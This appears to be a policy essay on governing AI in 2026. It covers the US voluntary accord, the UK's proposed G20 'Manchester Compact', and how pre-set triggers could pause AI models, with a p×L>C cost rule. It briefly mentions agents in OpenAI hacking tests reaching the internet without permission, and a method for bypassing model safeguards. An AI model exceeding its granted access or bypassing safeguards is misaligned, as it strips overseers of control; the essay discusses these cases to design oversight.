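Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. His administration prefers a voluntary accord. At a meeting on 3 December, six companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for their internal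 controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A White House task force has until about the start of February to recommend what else the government should do.

This arrangement is flexible, because companies can improve their controls whenever they learn something and the president can step in when he likes. But it isn't planned adaptation as McCray and colleagues use the term, because the government hasn't bound itself to re-examine anything. A company that follows the accord this year can also reconsider next year, perhaps when a competitor is about to overtake it.

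Congress could replace the accord with a law. From January the Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what the Democrats will do on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

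British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI was approaching a tipping point where it could improve itself without human direction. He was drawing on a letter in which the AI Security Institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

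Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs it in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should also be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

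The guardrails on control, reporting and checking cover most of what an adaptive regime needs, and a country that wrote them into law would have a decent one. The compact would only be a promise to pass such laws, and it would need the agreement of a US president who has dismissed international guardrails. The leaders' summit is in November 2027. By then, at METR's rate of growth, AI would be able to complete tasks about seven times as long as it can now. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait that long, and in the meantime he is asking companies to be transparent and offering them his institute's help, which they can refuse. Britain therefore has no power to stop a model, although its testers are better than those in the United States. The US government has stopped a model, but it hardly consulted its testers.

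### Triggers set in advance

Governments could save time by deciding beforehand what will happen when something goes wrong. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, and no official has to judge whether the panic is justified. China copied the idea in January 2016 with a lower threshold. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, which helped trigger the halts. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the scheme.

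An AI trigger can go wrong in similar ways. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* discusses the most popular trigger, the amount of computing power used in training. Developers can avoid it by keeping a training run just below the threshold, or by improving a finished model with methods that use little extra computing power. The article recommends using the threshold only to decide which models get a closer look, and letting an agency update it, as the EU does.

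The secret American benchmark is harder to game, because developers can't train a model to score just below a threshold they don't know. But a government can publish the threshold and keep only the questions secret. Driving examiners, for example, choose the route on the day but tell everyone what counts as a serious fault.

Triggers also have to go off when the danger is probably not real. Suppose that a pause costs C, that it would prevent a loss of L if the danger were real, and that the chance of this is p. The pause is worth ordering if

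p × L > C

If L is $1 trillion and C is $1 billion, officials should act whenever p is above 0.1%. Just above that threshold, 999 out of 1,000 pauses would turn out to be unnecessary. The rule would still be right, but few governments could survive many shutdowns like Fable's, which cut off hundreds of millions of people. In practice, the automatic step should therefore be inexpensive, such as a three-day halt to one kind of test or one internal use of a model.

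Such a trigger would have worked well in July's Hugging Face case. A rule that tests must stop when agents reach the internet without permission would have stopped OpenAI's hacking tests in late May, about six weeks before the attack. A published severity scale might have prevented the Fable shutdown in June. Anthropic has since proposed one that scores a method of bypassing safeguards on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first criterion. But Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the government should be wary of letting companies decide how serious their own failures are. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposes that the government collect reports of such incidents and assess their severity.

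The right trigger is easy to choose in hindsight. Someone also has to notice that the condition has been met, and in May that would have been OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in continuing. An embedded evaluator with authority to start the pause would be more reliable. Officials also need some discretion, because nobody can write a trigger for a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.

The two methods can be combined if the trigger starts a short pause and officials must give written reasons, open to appeal, for extending it. The law must also specify what happens if they don't decide in time. If the model goes back into use, the safeguard fails whenever the agency is overworked, as under OpenAI's blueprint. For the most dangerous systems, the pause should continue until an independent tester approves the restart. An understaffed agency could then delay a harmless model for months.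 A court could order the agency to decide, but only the legislature could provide the staff it needs to do so well.
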